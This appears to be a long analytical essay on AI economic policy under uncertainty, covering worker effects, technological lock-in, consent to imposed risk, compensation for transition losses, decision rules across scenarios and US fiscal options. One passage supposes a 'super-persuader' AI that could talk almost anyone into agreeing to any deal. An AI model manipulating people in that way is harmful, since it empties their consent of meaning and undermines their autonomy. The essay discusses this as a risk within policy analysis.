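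Many critics doubt that governments can tell which technologies will help workers. Their main target is a proposal for "pro-worker AI" by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, published by The Hamilton Project (2026). It sorts technologies into five kinds, including automation and labour augmentation. The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, objects that only one of the five, technology that creates new human tasks, is clearly good for workers. A tool that lets less skilled people do expert work raises their pay but may lower the experts' pay. Gans points out that universal schooling had the same effect on the few people who could already read, yet nobody calls it anti-worker.

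Korinek's own examples show how hard it is to sort innovations by their effect on workers. His memo *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* lists ride-hailing platforms among the innovations that raise demand for labour. According to the 2021 draft, such platforms seem to have reduced drivers' returns, because they increased the supply of driving faster than the demand for it. Both statements might be true, since a platform can create more work in total and still pay less for each hour. But an official deciding whether to fund the first such platform would have needed to know both facts in advance. Contrary to what the word "augmentation" suggests, the same draft also finds that a planner who wants higher wages should make machines rather than workers more productive if capital and labour complement each other, as most economists assume.

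Korinek concedes that judging an innovation before it exists is generally difficult. He offers four signs that it will help workers: the market for the product is large, labour's share in producing it is high, the innovation complements labour, and demand grows strongly when the price falls. The last sign would have been the important one for ride-hailing, but it is difficult to measure before the service is on sale.

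Gans also thinks economists should first identify something the market fails to price, as it failed to price pollution. This objection is weaker against Korinek and Stiglitz. In their basic model the market already maximises output, and they would interfere because the gains go to the wrong people and are expensive to redistribute. They also describe a market failure of the kind Gans asks for. Specialised workers are more productive but harder to replace, so they can demand higher pay. A firm may therefore choose a less productive method that keeps its workers replaceable. Steering the firm away from that choice would raise both output and wages.

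Governments can also steer innovation without picking products. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that labour is the most heavily taxed factor of production, which encourages companies to replace it. A government can lower that tax without predicting the effects of particular inventions. A special tax on AI is harder to design. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a broad definition of AI would tax harmless activities, a narrow one would invite avoidance, and companies might move abroad. There is some encouragement from energy policy, where *Power Couple?* (2026) reviews research in which higher energy prices and taxes shifted invention towards cleaner technologies. However, it is much easier to tell a wind turbine from a coal plant than to tell an AI system that will raise wages from one that will lower them. The objection is therefore strong against subsidising selected products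 but weak against changing general incentives.

If everyone ends up with the same goods in 2060, this argument gives no reason to prefer one path over another. But the goods must include more than money. Korinek notes that jobs also provide identity, status and social ties, so someone who receives 100 in wages and someone who receives 100 in benefits may be in different end states.

### Early accidents that last

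Small early accidents can cause lock-in. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people who choose one at a time between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it.

Suppose hospitals are choosing between an AI adviser that helps doctors diagnose patients and an autonomous system that diagnoses them alone. Half of the hospitals prefer each product, and each hospital gains 10 points from getting the one it prefers. Each earlier adopter adds 2 points to a product's value, because its maker learns from more cases and more staff know how to use it. While the two products have similar numbers of adopters, each hospital chooses the one it prefers. But if the autonomous system gets six hospitals ahead, its lead is worth 12 points, and even a hospital that prefers the adviser will choose the autonomous system. Every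 later hospital does the same, because each adoption increases the lead.

Arthur proved that with increasing returns like these, one technology eventually takes over the whole market. If earlier adopters made no difference, each product would end up with about half. According to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a page about a simulation of the model, the order of arrival affects the result. Suppose there are twelve hospitals, six preferring each product. If the two kinds alternate, each product gets six customers. If the same hospitals arrive with the six that prefer the autonomous system first, that system gets all twelve.

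The winner may also be the worse product. Suppose instead that all hospitals are alike, and that the autonomous system starts at 10 points and gains 1 with each adopter, while the adviser starts at 4 and gains 3. Every hospital chooses the autonomous system because it is worth more at the time. After twenty adoptions it is worth 30 points, but the adviser would have been worth 64. Arthur noted in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that the overall result can be inefficient even when every individual choice is rational.

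Reversing the result takes a larger subsidy as time passes. In the first example, when the autonomous system leads by six, a subsidy of just over 2 points is enough to get the next hospital that prefers the adviser to choose it. When the lead is twenty, the subsidy has to exceed 30 points. Collingridge observed that technologies become hard to change, and increasing returns are one reason why.

Some economists think that serious mistakes of this kind are rare. In 1990, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was faster. They argued that if a much better technology exists, its owner can profit by paying early users to switch. The adviser's maker, for instance, could give it away to the first ten hospitals and charge later ones. This argument is strong when someone owns the better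 option and has the money to promote it, but weaker for laws and customs, because nobody can sell a fairer employment law to one firm at a time and keep the profits.

Institutions do have increasing returns. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of railway track gauges, which are more valuable when more connecting lines use them. *Power Couple?* describes how infrastructure, regulation, skills and past investments keep carbon-based energy in place, but also asks why transitions ever happen if lock-in is so strong. One answer is that governments can move everyone at once. Sweden had driven on the left for generations, and no driver could safely change alone, but the whole country switched to the right on 3 September 1967. The hospitals in Arthur's model cannot switch together because they choose separately.

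Power can also preserve an institution that benefits hardly anyone. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) warns that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the public or of wider elites. This would be more dangerous than the lock-in Arthur describes, because better alternatives would not weaken it and the people with the power to change course would be those who gain from keeping it. We can't use Arthur's model to judge how likely this is.

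The model fits values least well. People find it easier to live by norms their neighbours share, which resembles increasing returns. But while hospitals can compare two products by how many patients recover, comparing values raises Nordmann's problem of which standard to judge by, so it is unclear what "inefficient" would mean. Widely shared values can also change quickly. Gallup found that US support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. A claim that AI will fix people's values in place therefore needs a specific mechanism, such as control over what children learn, rather than an analogy with keyboards.

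### Risk without consent

Suppose that the developers of AGI expose everyone to the same 1% risk of death on two paths, but ask for and get people's consent beforehand only on the first. Nobody dies on either path, and in 2060 everyone is equally well off on both. The outcomes and people's prospects beforehand are the same, but many people would say that the developers wronged others on the second path, and if they are right, the path matters in itself.

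Bostrom and colleagues build on this thought. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. In outline, the argument is:

1. The arrival of AI far more capable than humans would carry some risk of catastrophe.
2. The risk would fall on everyone, including people who take no part in the project and never agreed to it.
3. It is unfair to expose people to a risk for the sake of a benefit and then keep the whole benefit.
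4. If things turn out well, everyone who bore the risk should therefore get a commensurate share of the gains.

The conclusion is about who has what at the end, but it rests on what happened earlier. The developers owe the girl her share, like wages, so they may not withhold it as they could a gift.

A critic can reply that ordinary life would be impossible if people needed consent, or had to pay, for every risk they impose. Drivers, for example, endanger pedestrians. But that risk is small and roughly mutual, since most pedestrians benefit from roads and many also drive. The girl imposes no comparable risk on the developers. Bostrom and colleagues themselves caution that charging people for the risks they create, without rewarding them for the benefits, could discourage useful experiments. If AI would bring the village cheap medicine anyway, that medicine may already be part of her share.

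Compensation in advance would probably be unaffordable. In 2023, the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $13.2 million. At that rate, compensating one person for a 1% risk of death would cost $132,000, and compensating eight billion people would take about ten years of the world's output. Using lower values for people in poor countries would reduce the total but would hardly be fairer. The payment would have to come from the gains, so the developers would need to make a binding promise before taking the risk. Without that promise, the girl depends on the goodwill of whoever controls the money later.

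### The vector field

Universal benefit is one of several desiderata, or desirable features, that Bostrom and colleagues propose for a world approaching superintelligence. The desiderata also cover efficiency and the treatment of digital minds, but those on allocation and process are the most relevant here.

| Area | Desideratum | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Universal benefit | Everyone alive at the transition, and anyone else it could harm, gets a share of the gains. |
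| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity | When a tiny fraction of all resources would be enough, society satisfies the many needs and ideals that people oppose only because of their cost. |
| Allocation | Continuity | Order survives, and wealth and power do not become more concentrated or change hands more than necessary. |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding | Those in charge can reason from first principles, understand the technology and get the most important things roughly right. |
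| Process | Speed and decisiveness | Governments can act quickly and worldwide, or can slow development enough to decide at their own pace. |
| Process | Adaptability | Laws and norms can change to suit the new circumstances. |

Bostrom and colleagues base this list on a method they call a "vector field" rather than on a single moral theory. In mathematics, a vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Here, each point is a moral or political position that someone might hold today, and its arrow shows how a person with that position should change her policy if superintelligence were coming. The weight she should then give equality, for example, depends on both the weight she gives it now and the new circumstances. The method is useful if many arrows point in roughly the same direction, because people who start from different positions can then agree on a change.

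Bostrom and colleagues' clearest case is extreme wealth. In 2017, 5% of the world's output would have provided about $530 a year for each person. If output grew to about 75 times that level, the same 5% would provide $40,000. Someone who opposes a basic income today because it is expensive and pays little could support one then, without becoming any more generous. They argue that for a state that rich, giving 0.1% rather than nothing might matter much more than giving 10% rather than 0.1%.

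The path can also matter because nobody knows for sure who will build advanced AI. Most people gain less from a second million dollars than from the first, so almost everyone would benefit from an agreement now to share the gains later, much as homeowners benefit from fire insurance. The same applies to power, since most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

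The arrows do not always point the same way. Continuity protects present holdings, so it suits a landowner better than her tenant. Bostrom and colleagues concede in a footnote that if everyone swapped places at random, people who start out poor would gain on average. They reply that people who care about the poor usually want less inequality, not a few lucky swaps. That is true, but a tenant may still reasonably want a bigger change than continuity allows. Bostrom and colleagues also aim for neutrality among views and interests held by "influential actors", a group that would not normally include a girl in an Azerbaijani village. Her claim is on the list only because many influential people accept the norm of fairness behind it.

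Most of the process desiderata, such as wisdom, speed and adaptability, are valuable mainly because they lead to better results, so they don't show that the path matters in itself. Political participation also improves results, because it gives decision-makers information and makes them consider more people's interests. A very capable AI might achieve both without asking anyone. But if people also have a right to take part in decisions about their own lives, an AI that made those decisions for them would deprive them of that right, even if every decision was correct.

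### Historical principles

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic statement of the view that history matters. He distinguished end-state principles, which judge a distribution by its structure at one moment, from historical principles, which judge it by how it came about. For example, deciding whether a murderer in prison has an unjustly small share requires considering how he came to have so little, as well as how little he has.

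In Nozick's theory, people are entitled to what they acquired justly, or received from someone who was entitled to it and gave it freely. Anyone who gained by force, theft or fraud must correct the injustice. Suppose two AI companies each end up with a tenth of the world's wealth. One sold useful products to willing customers, and the other stole its first model from a rival. An end-state principle must treat the two fortunes alike. Nozick would allow the first and condemn the second. Most people would agree that they differ, including many who would tax both companies heavily.

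Nozick's theory also has the uncomfortable consequence that a company could justly acquire almost everything through billions of voluntary sales. He asked readers to start from whatever distribution they consider just, and then to imagine that a million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, and Nozick saw no injustice in this because everyone paid willingly. The best objection is that such sales also affect people who took no part in them. A million fans can make Chamberlain rich without making anyone else subject to him, but the customers of a dominant AI company may together give it power over people who never bought anything. Someone who accepts this objection can still think that history matters, but not that it is all that matters.

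Imposed risk is difficult for Nozick too. If people have a right not to be killed, it is unclear how small a risk of killing them must be before someone may impose it without their permission. He could find no principled threshold. If every tiny risk violates a right, nobody may drive or fly, but if none does, a company could risk everyone's life and owe nothing if no one is harmed.

Asking for consent is also harder when the risk is global. If eight billion people each had a veto, at least one would surely use it. Votes by parliaments are a workable substitute, but many people live under governments they did not choose, and a parliament can only speak for its own country. Delay also affects people without their consent. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might save some of them. Defenders of consent can plausibly answer that exposing healthy people to a new danger is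 worse than failing to remove an old one, though this is less convincing to someone with a fatal illness.

Technology could also make consent less meaningful. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that can talk almost anyone into almost any deal. A company with one could get every person on Earth to agree, and their agreement would prove very little. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser of her own. On a path where persuasive systems spread before such advisers do, people's signatures would be poor evidence that they accepted the risk.

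### People who lose before the gains arrive

Suppose bookkeepers earn 100 a year, and that everyone earns 150 from 2040 onwards on either of two paths. During the 2030s, bookkeepers still earn 100 a year on the gradual path but only 60 on the abrupt one. A bookkeeper who works through the decade and dies in 2040 earns 400 less on the abrupt path and never receives the higher income.

The argument that this makes the abrupt path worse has a factual premise and a moral one. The factual premise is that some people lose during the transition and later gain too little, if anything, to make up for their losses. The moral premise is that a gain for one person does not by itself compensate another. Philosophers as different as Robert Nozick and John Rawls have defended the moral premise on the ground that each person has only one life.

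Later gains do not automatically compensate even the people who live to enjoy them. A bookkeeper who is 30 in 2030 will have the higher income for decades on the abrupt path, but she would have the same income from 2040 on the gradual path. When the end states are the same, the later gains are no reason to accept the earlier losses. They count in favour of the abrupt path only if it makes them larger or brings them sooner.

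British workers went through a long transition of this kind. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Korinek is right that the Industrial Revolution led to large wage increases over 250 years, but most of those increases came too late to help a handloom weaver of the 1820s, whose trade was collapsing.

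The Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which economists have long used, only appears to avoid the problem. It counts a change as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. The dead bookkeeper gets no benefit from money that others could have paid her.

A better reply is that governments can borrow in the 2030s, pay each bookkeeper 40 a year, and repay the debt from the higher incomes of the 2040s. Governments have borrowed over far longer periods. In 1833, the British Parliament approved £20 million to compensate slave owners, and the Treasury paid off the last of the resulting debt only in 2015. The enslaved people received nothing, which suggests that compensation tends to go to those with political influence.

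Borrowing therefore weakens the argument considerably, but borrowing relies on gains that may not come. If AI takes the bookkeepers' work and then produces smaller gains than expected, later taxpayers inherit the debt without the income to repay it. Money also cannot make up for every loss, such as harm to a child's schooling years earlier. Korinek cites research that people who lose their jobs suffer worse physical and mental health and more family disruption, and that their children do less well in education.

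Someone who cares only about outcomes can accept nearly all of this. She can add up how well each person's whole life goes on each path, instead of looking only at 2060, and the bookkeeper's bad decade will then count against the abrupt path. Transition losses therefore show that more than the final situation matters, but not that history matters in Nozick's sense. She and a critic would disagree about whether enough small gains for other people could outweigh that bad decade. If the abrupt path gives a million consumers slightly cheaper accounts during the 2030s, the total may be higher on that path, but the bookkeeper can still ask why she should bear such a loss so that they can save a little money.

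Her case is especially strong if the government could have protected her cheaply. An insurance fund or a borrowing plan is easiest to set up before anyone knows which jobs will go, because most voters can still imagine needing it. By the time the government knows the abrupt path is under way, the bookkeepers may be a small group asking everyone else for money.

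## Rules for choosing when the scenario is unknown

A government may have to set up an insurance fund for bookkeepers before anyone knows which jobs will disappear. An option that does best in one scenario may do worst in another, so filling in the evaluation grid doesn't settle the choice. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for judging an option by its results across all the scenarios. The invented grid below shows how these rules differ. Each number is the total welfare of everyone in a country, regardless of how it is divided, and the scenarios differ in how capable AI turns out to be.

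| Option | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** build fast and tax later | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| **B:** build fast with a public ownership stake | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| **C:** build slowly | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Under option A, companies build AI as fast as they can, and the government plans to tax the gains once they appear. This works well unless progress is extreme, in which case the owners become powerful enough to block the tax. Under B, the government buys shares in AI companies at the start. The shares are a poor investment if progress is modest, but they bring in a large public income if AI replaces most workers. Under C, the country uses so little AI that the scenario hardly matters. No option dominates another, because none is at least as good as another in every scenario and better in at least one.

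### Four rules

Let wᵢⱼ be the welfare that option i produces in scenario j, and let pⱼ be the probability of that scenario.

Under the **expected value** rule, the best option is the one with the highest Σⱼ pⱼwᵢⱼ, its average result weighted by probability. If the three scenarios have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, A scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.4 × 14 + 0.1 × 4 = 10.0. B scores 8.6 and C scores 7.0, so A is the best option.

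**Maximin** selects the option with the highest worst-case result, minⱼ wᵢⱼ. The worst results are 4 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C, so it selects C.

**Minimax regret.** The regret of an option in a scenario is maxₖ wₖⱼ − wᵢⱼ, the gap between its result and the best result available there. Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The rule picks B:

| Regret | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Largest |
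|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| **B** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **C** | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

**Satisficing** means setting a floor f and accepting any option with wᵢⱼ ≥ f in every scenario. A floor of 6 excludes A and leaves B and C, so the government needs a second rule to choose between them. If it uses expected value, it chooses B.

Three ministers could therefore agree on every number in the grid and still choose three different options.

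### Expected value without agreed probabilities

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and under deep uncertainty the parties can't agree on them, but they may not need to agree closely. If the modest and substantial scenarios are equally likely and the extreme one has probability p, the expected value of A is 11 − 7p and that of B is 8.5 + 3.5p, so B overtakes A once p passes about 24%. Someone who puts the extreme scenario at 5% and someone who puts it at 20% can therefore both vote for A. The economists who gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average would also favor A, if their scenario matched the extreme one here. If one party says 10% and the other 40%, the calculation doesn't settle the choice, but it does show them that they need to discuss the probability of the extreme scenario.

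Another complaint is that averaging treats a gain of 4 as making up for an equally likely loss of 4, even if the loss would leave the country destitute. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that the theory doesn't require this. A person can maximise expected utility and have utility rise more and more slowly as welfare grows. For example, if each doubling of welfare adds the same utility, B overtakes A at about 19% instead of 24%.

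A harder problem is that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes can dominate the calculation. Suppose someone claims that B has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster that would reduce welfare by 20 million units. Accepting this claim adds 20 to B's expected value, which is more than everything else in its row. A government could ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but then it might ignore a hundred separate dangers that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, even though the chance that at least one occurs is nearly 10%. This problem has no accepted solution, but a planner can at least report the verdict with and without the tiny probability, so that readers can see whether it depends on a guess about one remote event.

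The case for choosing by expected value is strongest when the same kind of gamble comes up many times. A law that cuts the risk of dying on the road will save close to the expected number of lives, because there are so many journeys. Very capable AI may arrive only once. A defender of expected value can answer that governments take many different gambles, and that good and bad luck tend to cancel out across them. This answer works for most policies, but not for one that could ruin the country before the other gambles pay off.

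### The price of caution

Maximin avoids the argument about probabilities by ignoring them, so it would choose C over A even if the extreme scenario had a one-in-a-billion chance. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that link the economy and the climate, describes maximin decisions as often too conservative.

In this grid, C is also worse in every scenario than a weighted average of 60% A and 40% B, which gives 7.2, 12.8 and 7.2. So whatever the probabilities are, at least one of A and B must have a higher expected value than C.

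This is a stronger point than the fact that C is never the best option in any single scenario, because such an option can still be the right choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson in which a doctor can give her patient a drug that nearly cures a skin complaint, or choose between two others. One of those two cures it completely and the other kills, but she can't tell which is which. The first drug is certain not to be the best, but she should obviously prescribe it, and with even odds it also has by far the highest expected value, so it can be defended in a way that C can't.

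Supporters of maximin usually reserve it for cases where the worst outcome is intolerable and gains above the minimum matter little. If a welfare of 6 meant famine and 7 meant enough food for everyone, choosing C would make sense. But then the gap between 6 and 7 would matter far more than the gap between 7 and 14, and the numbers in the grid would be misleading. Much of the case for maximin is therefore an argument for using welfare numbers that reflect how bad disasters are.

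Maximin's choice can also change because of something that affects all options equally. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) describes a test called "bonus invariance", which requires that adding the same amount to every entry in a column not change the choice. Suppose other countries would send aid worth 5 in the extreme scenario, whichever option the government had chosen. The worst results become 8 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C, so maximin switches from C to A. Expected value and minimax regret pass this test because the aid leaves the differences between options unchanged. A supporter of maximin can fairly reply that the aid removes the danger that made A unacceptable.

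Satisficing is less extreme, but its result depends on where the floor is set. A floor of 4 accepts all three options, a floor of 7 accepts only C, and a floor of 8 accepts none. Any floor above 5.9 would also reject an option that scored 5.9 in one scenario and 100 in the other two. The rule is most convincing when the floor marks a real threshold, such as the level below which a country can't pay for pensions and hospitals. If a government sets the floor after seeing the grid, it is in effect just choosing its favourite option.

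### How a rejected option can change the choice

Minimax regret is less pessimistic than maximin, and researchers use it for problems as large as climate change. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies across 100 published model structures. It combines two rules, using expected value for uncertain numbers within a model and minimax regret across the models because there is no strong consensus on which structure is right.

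However, the rule has a serious flaw. Suppose an adviser adds option D, which yields 14 if AI progress is modest and 0 in the other two scenarios. The best available result in the modest scenario rises from 8 to 14, so every other option's regret in that scenario rises by 6.

| Regret with D available | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| **B** | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
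| **C** | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| **D** | 0 | 14 | 12 | 14 |

Adding D changes the rule's choice from B to C, even though the rule rejects D by a wide margin and nothing about B or C has changed. Because C is permissible only when D is on the list, minimax regret violates an axiom that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls contraction consistency. This axiom requires an option that is permissible in a larger set to remain permissible when other options are removed.

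This matters in politics because whoever writes the list of proposals could influence the choice. An official who wants slow development could get it by adding a reckless proposal that she knows will lose.

The government could screen out bad options before calculating regret. Requiring every option to yield at least 3 in each scenario would exclude D, keep the other three and make B the choice again. But the official could then propose an option that yields 14, 3 and 3, which meets the requirement and makes C the choice again. A better precaution is to repeat the calculation with each losing option removed in turn. If the winner changes, the result depends on which options were listed and needs another argument.

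### Hypothetical retrospection

In 2007, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a procedure that uses hindsight without relying on regret. It has four steps:

1. For each option, look for the futures in which choosing it would be hardest to defend.
2. Imagine that one of these futures has come true, including everything that happened on the way there.
3. Look back and judge the decision by your present values and by what the decision-maker knew at the time.
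4. Choose an option that is morally acceptable from every such viewpoint.

Hansson gives the example of a factory owner who buys an expensive fire alarm for a temporary building. No fire breaks out, yet he can defend the purchase because a fire was possible and the alarm might have saved lives. Had there been a fire, he might have wished he had bought a sprinkler system that cost far more. He could still believe he was right not to, since a fire was unlikely and the cost would have ruled out other investments.

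On the grid with the original probabilities, B passes this test if progress turns out to be modest. The country has 6 instead of the 8 it would have had under A, but the minister can say there was a one-in-ten chance of a future in which the public stake would mean 12 instead of 4. The stake is like the fire alarm. B also passes in the substantial scenario, where the country gives up 3 but is still rich.

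If the government chooses C and progress turns out to be substantial, the country gets half of what it could have had. The minister can't defend the choice by saying she was guarding against the extreme scenario, because B would have protected the country better in that scenario and given it 4 more points in this one. C beats B only in the modest scenario, by one point. C fails unless slow development guards against something the numbers omit, such as losing control of the AI systems.

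A is hardest to defend in the extreme scenario. The minister can truthfully say that A had the highest expected value, but her critics will answer that she knew of a 10% chance that the owners would become too powerful to tax, and that B's expected welfare was only 1.4 lower. If a welfare of 4 means that many families can't afford food, most people would side with the critics, just as they would blame an owner who skipped the alarm when the chance of fire was 10%. On that judgement, B is the only option that passes.

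Retrospection makes the same choice as minimax regret here, but for a different reason. If the extreme scenario had a one-in-10,000 chance, A's regret there would still be 8, and minimax regret would still pick B. Under retrospection, the minister could then defend A even after the disaster, as the factory owner could defend doing without sprinklers. Adding D doesn't change retrospection's choice of B. If progress is modest, someone may tell the minister that she missed a welfare of 14 by choosing B, but she can reply that D had an even chance of leaving the country with nothing.

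Sometimes no option is defensible in every scenario. Hansson advises choosing the option whose worst failure is least serious. Suppose the constitution forbids the government to own shares, so only A and C remain. Suppose also that A is indefensible in the extreme scenario because it leaves families hungry, and C is indefensible in the substantial one because it leaves the country half as rich as it could be. If hunger is the worse failure, C is the better choice by this rule.

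*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) turns the procedure into an algorithm with a different fallback. The fallback adds up the probabilities of the futures in which each option is acceptable and chooses the option with the highest total. A is 90% likely to be acceptable and C is 60% likely, so the algorithm would choose A. This fallback accounts for how likely an option is to fail but not how badly, so it is unsuitable for decisions that could end in catastrophe.

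The algorithm compares options by the moral principles their outcomes violate. It counts a violation against an option only if a rival's outcome did not violate the same principle and the violation was more probable under that option than under the rival when the decision was made. Kolker and colleagues tried this on an automated library that could help a student on the night before a test by recommending a book that all the other students had borrowed. They put the student's chance of passing at 30% without the recommendation and 54% with it. The algorithm recommended the book when only passing mattered, but not when they added a rule against misusing the other students' data.

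In the utilitarian version, the two questions are whether the rival produced more utility and whether it had the higher expected utility. On a single scale of welfare, the option with the highest expected value can never lose this comparison, so the algorithm would always choose it. Hypothetical retrospection therefore leads to a different choice from maximizing expected value only if the evaluator adds another moral idea, such as a duty not to leave people destitute.

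This supports the complaint that the procedure leaves the evaluator with the difficult part, which is deciding what is acceptable. Hansson accepts that the procedure is a framework for argument and not a complete moral theory. Another complaint is that imagining a future adds nothing, because the evaluator still has the same facts and values afterward. He replies that hindsight makes people take consequences more seriously. It may also make them overestimate how likely the imagined future is, as Tetlock's participants did, so an evaluator should write down her probabilities before she starts.

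### Robust decision making

All of these rules are for choosing from a fixed list of options. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, who set out the idea of deep uncertainty, developed robust decision making, a method for improving the list. Analysts begin with a proposed plan instead of an agreed forecast. They run the plan through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for what its failures have in common. They then revise the plan and test it again. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well under a wide range of assumptions, even if it is not the best plan under any of them.

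*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends this method to governments because preparing for a broad set of AI crises would cost far more than any government could afford. It prioritizes preparations that are valuable in many futures and cheap protection against the most severe ones. It also advises reviewing the plan whenever events pass "signposts" that the parties agreed on in advance.

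Analysts who tested A would soon find that it fails when AI makes owners rich and powerful before the government can tax them. They might add a small public stake that grows automatically if the capital share of national income passes a set level. Suppose this option, E, yields 7, 13 and 10 in the three scenarios. Its expected value is 9.7, close to A's 10.0, its worst result equals C's, and its largest regret is only 2. Designing E is more useful than arguing about which rule to use for A, B and C. But if companies persuade the legislature to cancel the automatic purchases, E might yield 7, 13 and 4, which is worse than A in two scenarios and no better in the third. The analysts should therefore test the plan against political failure as well as economic surprises.

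Robustness can look more objective than it is. A plan that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 computer runs doesn't have a 90% chance of success, because the runs are not equally likely and the analysts chose which assumptions to vary. The method is better for finding out how a plan could fail than for measuring how likely it is to work.

### US fiscal policy in four scenarios

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) compare US tax and spending policies across four 30-year scenarios. They consider it exceedingly difficult to assign probabilities to the scenarios, and do not do so.

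| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Reduction in workers | Who gets the extra income | Effect on federal debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rising tide lifts all boats | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | −39% of GDP |
| Inequality increases | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | −49% of GDP |
| Jobs are lost and new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | −49% of GDP |
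| Capital wins, with permanent job losses | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | −49% of GDP |

Without these effects, official projections show the debt rising from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% after three decades. AI would therefore slow the rise in debt in every scenario but not stop it. Much of the improvement may not happen, because in the first scenario 30 of the 39 points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, and Congress has rarely let that happen for long.

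The fourth scenario weakens the case for option A, because "tax later" raises the least, relative to the gains, when people most need the money. The economy grows by an extra 35% over the 30 years, compared with 16% in the other scenarios, but the debt improves no more than in the second. This is because Dynan and colleagues expect the government to collect only about 15% of the new capital income, compared with about 26% of the top fifth's income in general. If the same gains went to both workers and owners in the top fifth, the debt would be lower by 94% of GDP.

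Several policies suit only some of the scenarios. A universal basic income of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending today apart from defence and interest. Such a programme might make sense if millions of people could never find work again, but it would be a very expensive response to the first scenario. Earlier retirement would free up jobs for younger people in the fourth scenario but worsen a labour shortage in the first. Higher taxes on capital would raise useful revenue in the scenarios where inequality grows, but they would also discourage investment.

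Dynan and colleagues think policies that are useful in several scenarios would be especially valuable. One of their two examples of what the government might start on a small scale now is a modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme from 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It offered training, longer unemployment benefits and, for workers aged 50 or over, wage insurance that paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. In its final years the programme capped these payments at $10,000 in total, so someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 a year would have reached the cap in one year. The programme does not cover people who lost their jobs after June 2022.

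Help of this kind is useful even if AI disappoints, because trade and older technologies will continue to put people out of work. There is also some evidence that it works. Studies cited by Dynan and colleagues found that wage insurance substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run, though long-run earnings were not notably different. Training results vary widely, and the best programmes prepare people for jobs that local employers need to fill. Wage insurance is weakest in the fourth scenario, because it pays nothing to someone who never finds another job.

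Their other example is a sovereign wealth fund, a public investment fund that would start by buying a modest amount of shares. It resembles option B on a small scale. A small fund would limit the losses if prices fell, but it would also offer little protection. If the government bought $100 billion of shares and they rose tenfold, the proceeds would cover a single payment of about $3,000 to each American. The fund would be valuable mainly because the government could enlarge it quickly.

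The case for both policies is plausible but unproven. Dynan and colleagues say the costs might not be large, but they leave a proper evaluation to others. AI also raises productivity in all four scenarios. Dynan and colleagues leave out a future in which AI has only small effects, since that future would raise no significant new issues for fiscal policy. A test of robustness should still include it, because insurance against AI would look most wasteful there.

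### Waiting and adapting

A government can also postpone the decision. Dynan and colleagues see an important advantage in waiting, because the government could then direct its policies at problems that had actually appeared. In the grid, a government that learned the scenario before choosing the best option would get 8, 14 or 12, for an expected value of 10.8. That is only 0.8 more than A's, so waiting is not worth it if the delay reduces the value by more than 0.8.

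The calculation also assumes that every option is still available at the end. In the extreme scenario, the government gets 12 only if it can still buy its stake after learning how powerful AI has become. Dynan and colleagues warn that the owners may be able to prevent the purchase by then. The delay can also be long. Competition from China eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, and much of the policy debate came only after the damage was entrenched. Waiting is therefore safest for choices that will remain open, such as the rate of unemployment benefit, and most dangerous for choices about who owns and controls AI.

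Building slowly can be another way to wait. The grid treats C as permanent, but a government could build slowly for the first fifth of the period and then switch to whichever option suits the scenario. If welfare builds up evenly over time, this yields 7.8, 12.6 and 11 in the three scenarios. Its expected value is 10.04, slightly above A's, and its worst result is better than C's. But this depends on the government learning which scenario it faces during the slow years. If nobody can tell how much AI will be able to do without building it, the government will know no more at the end of those years than at the start. If it then chooses A, the expected value is only 9.4. Advocates and opponents of a pause should therefore ask what researchers could find out during it, and whether the country could change course afterwards.

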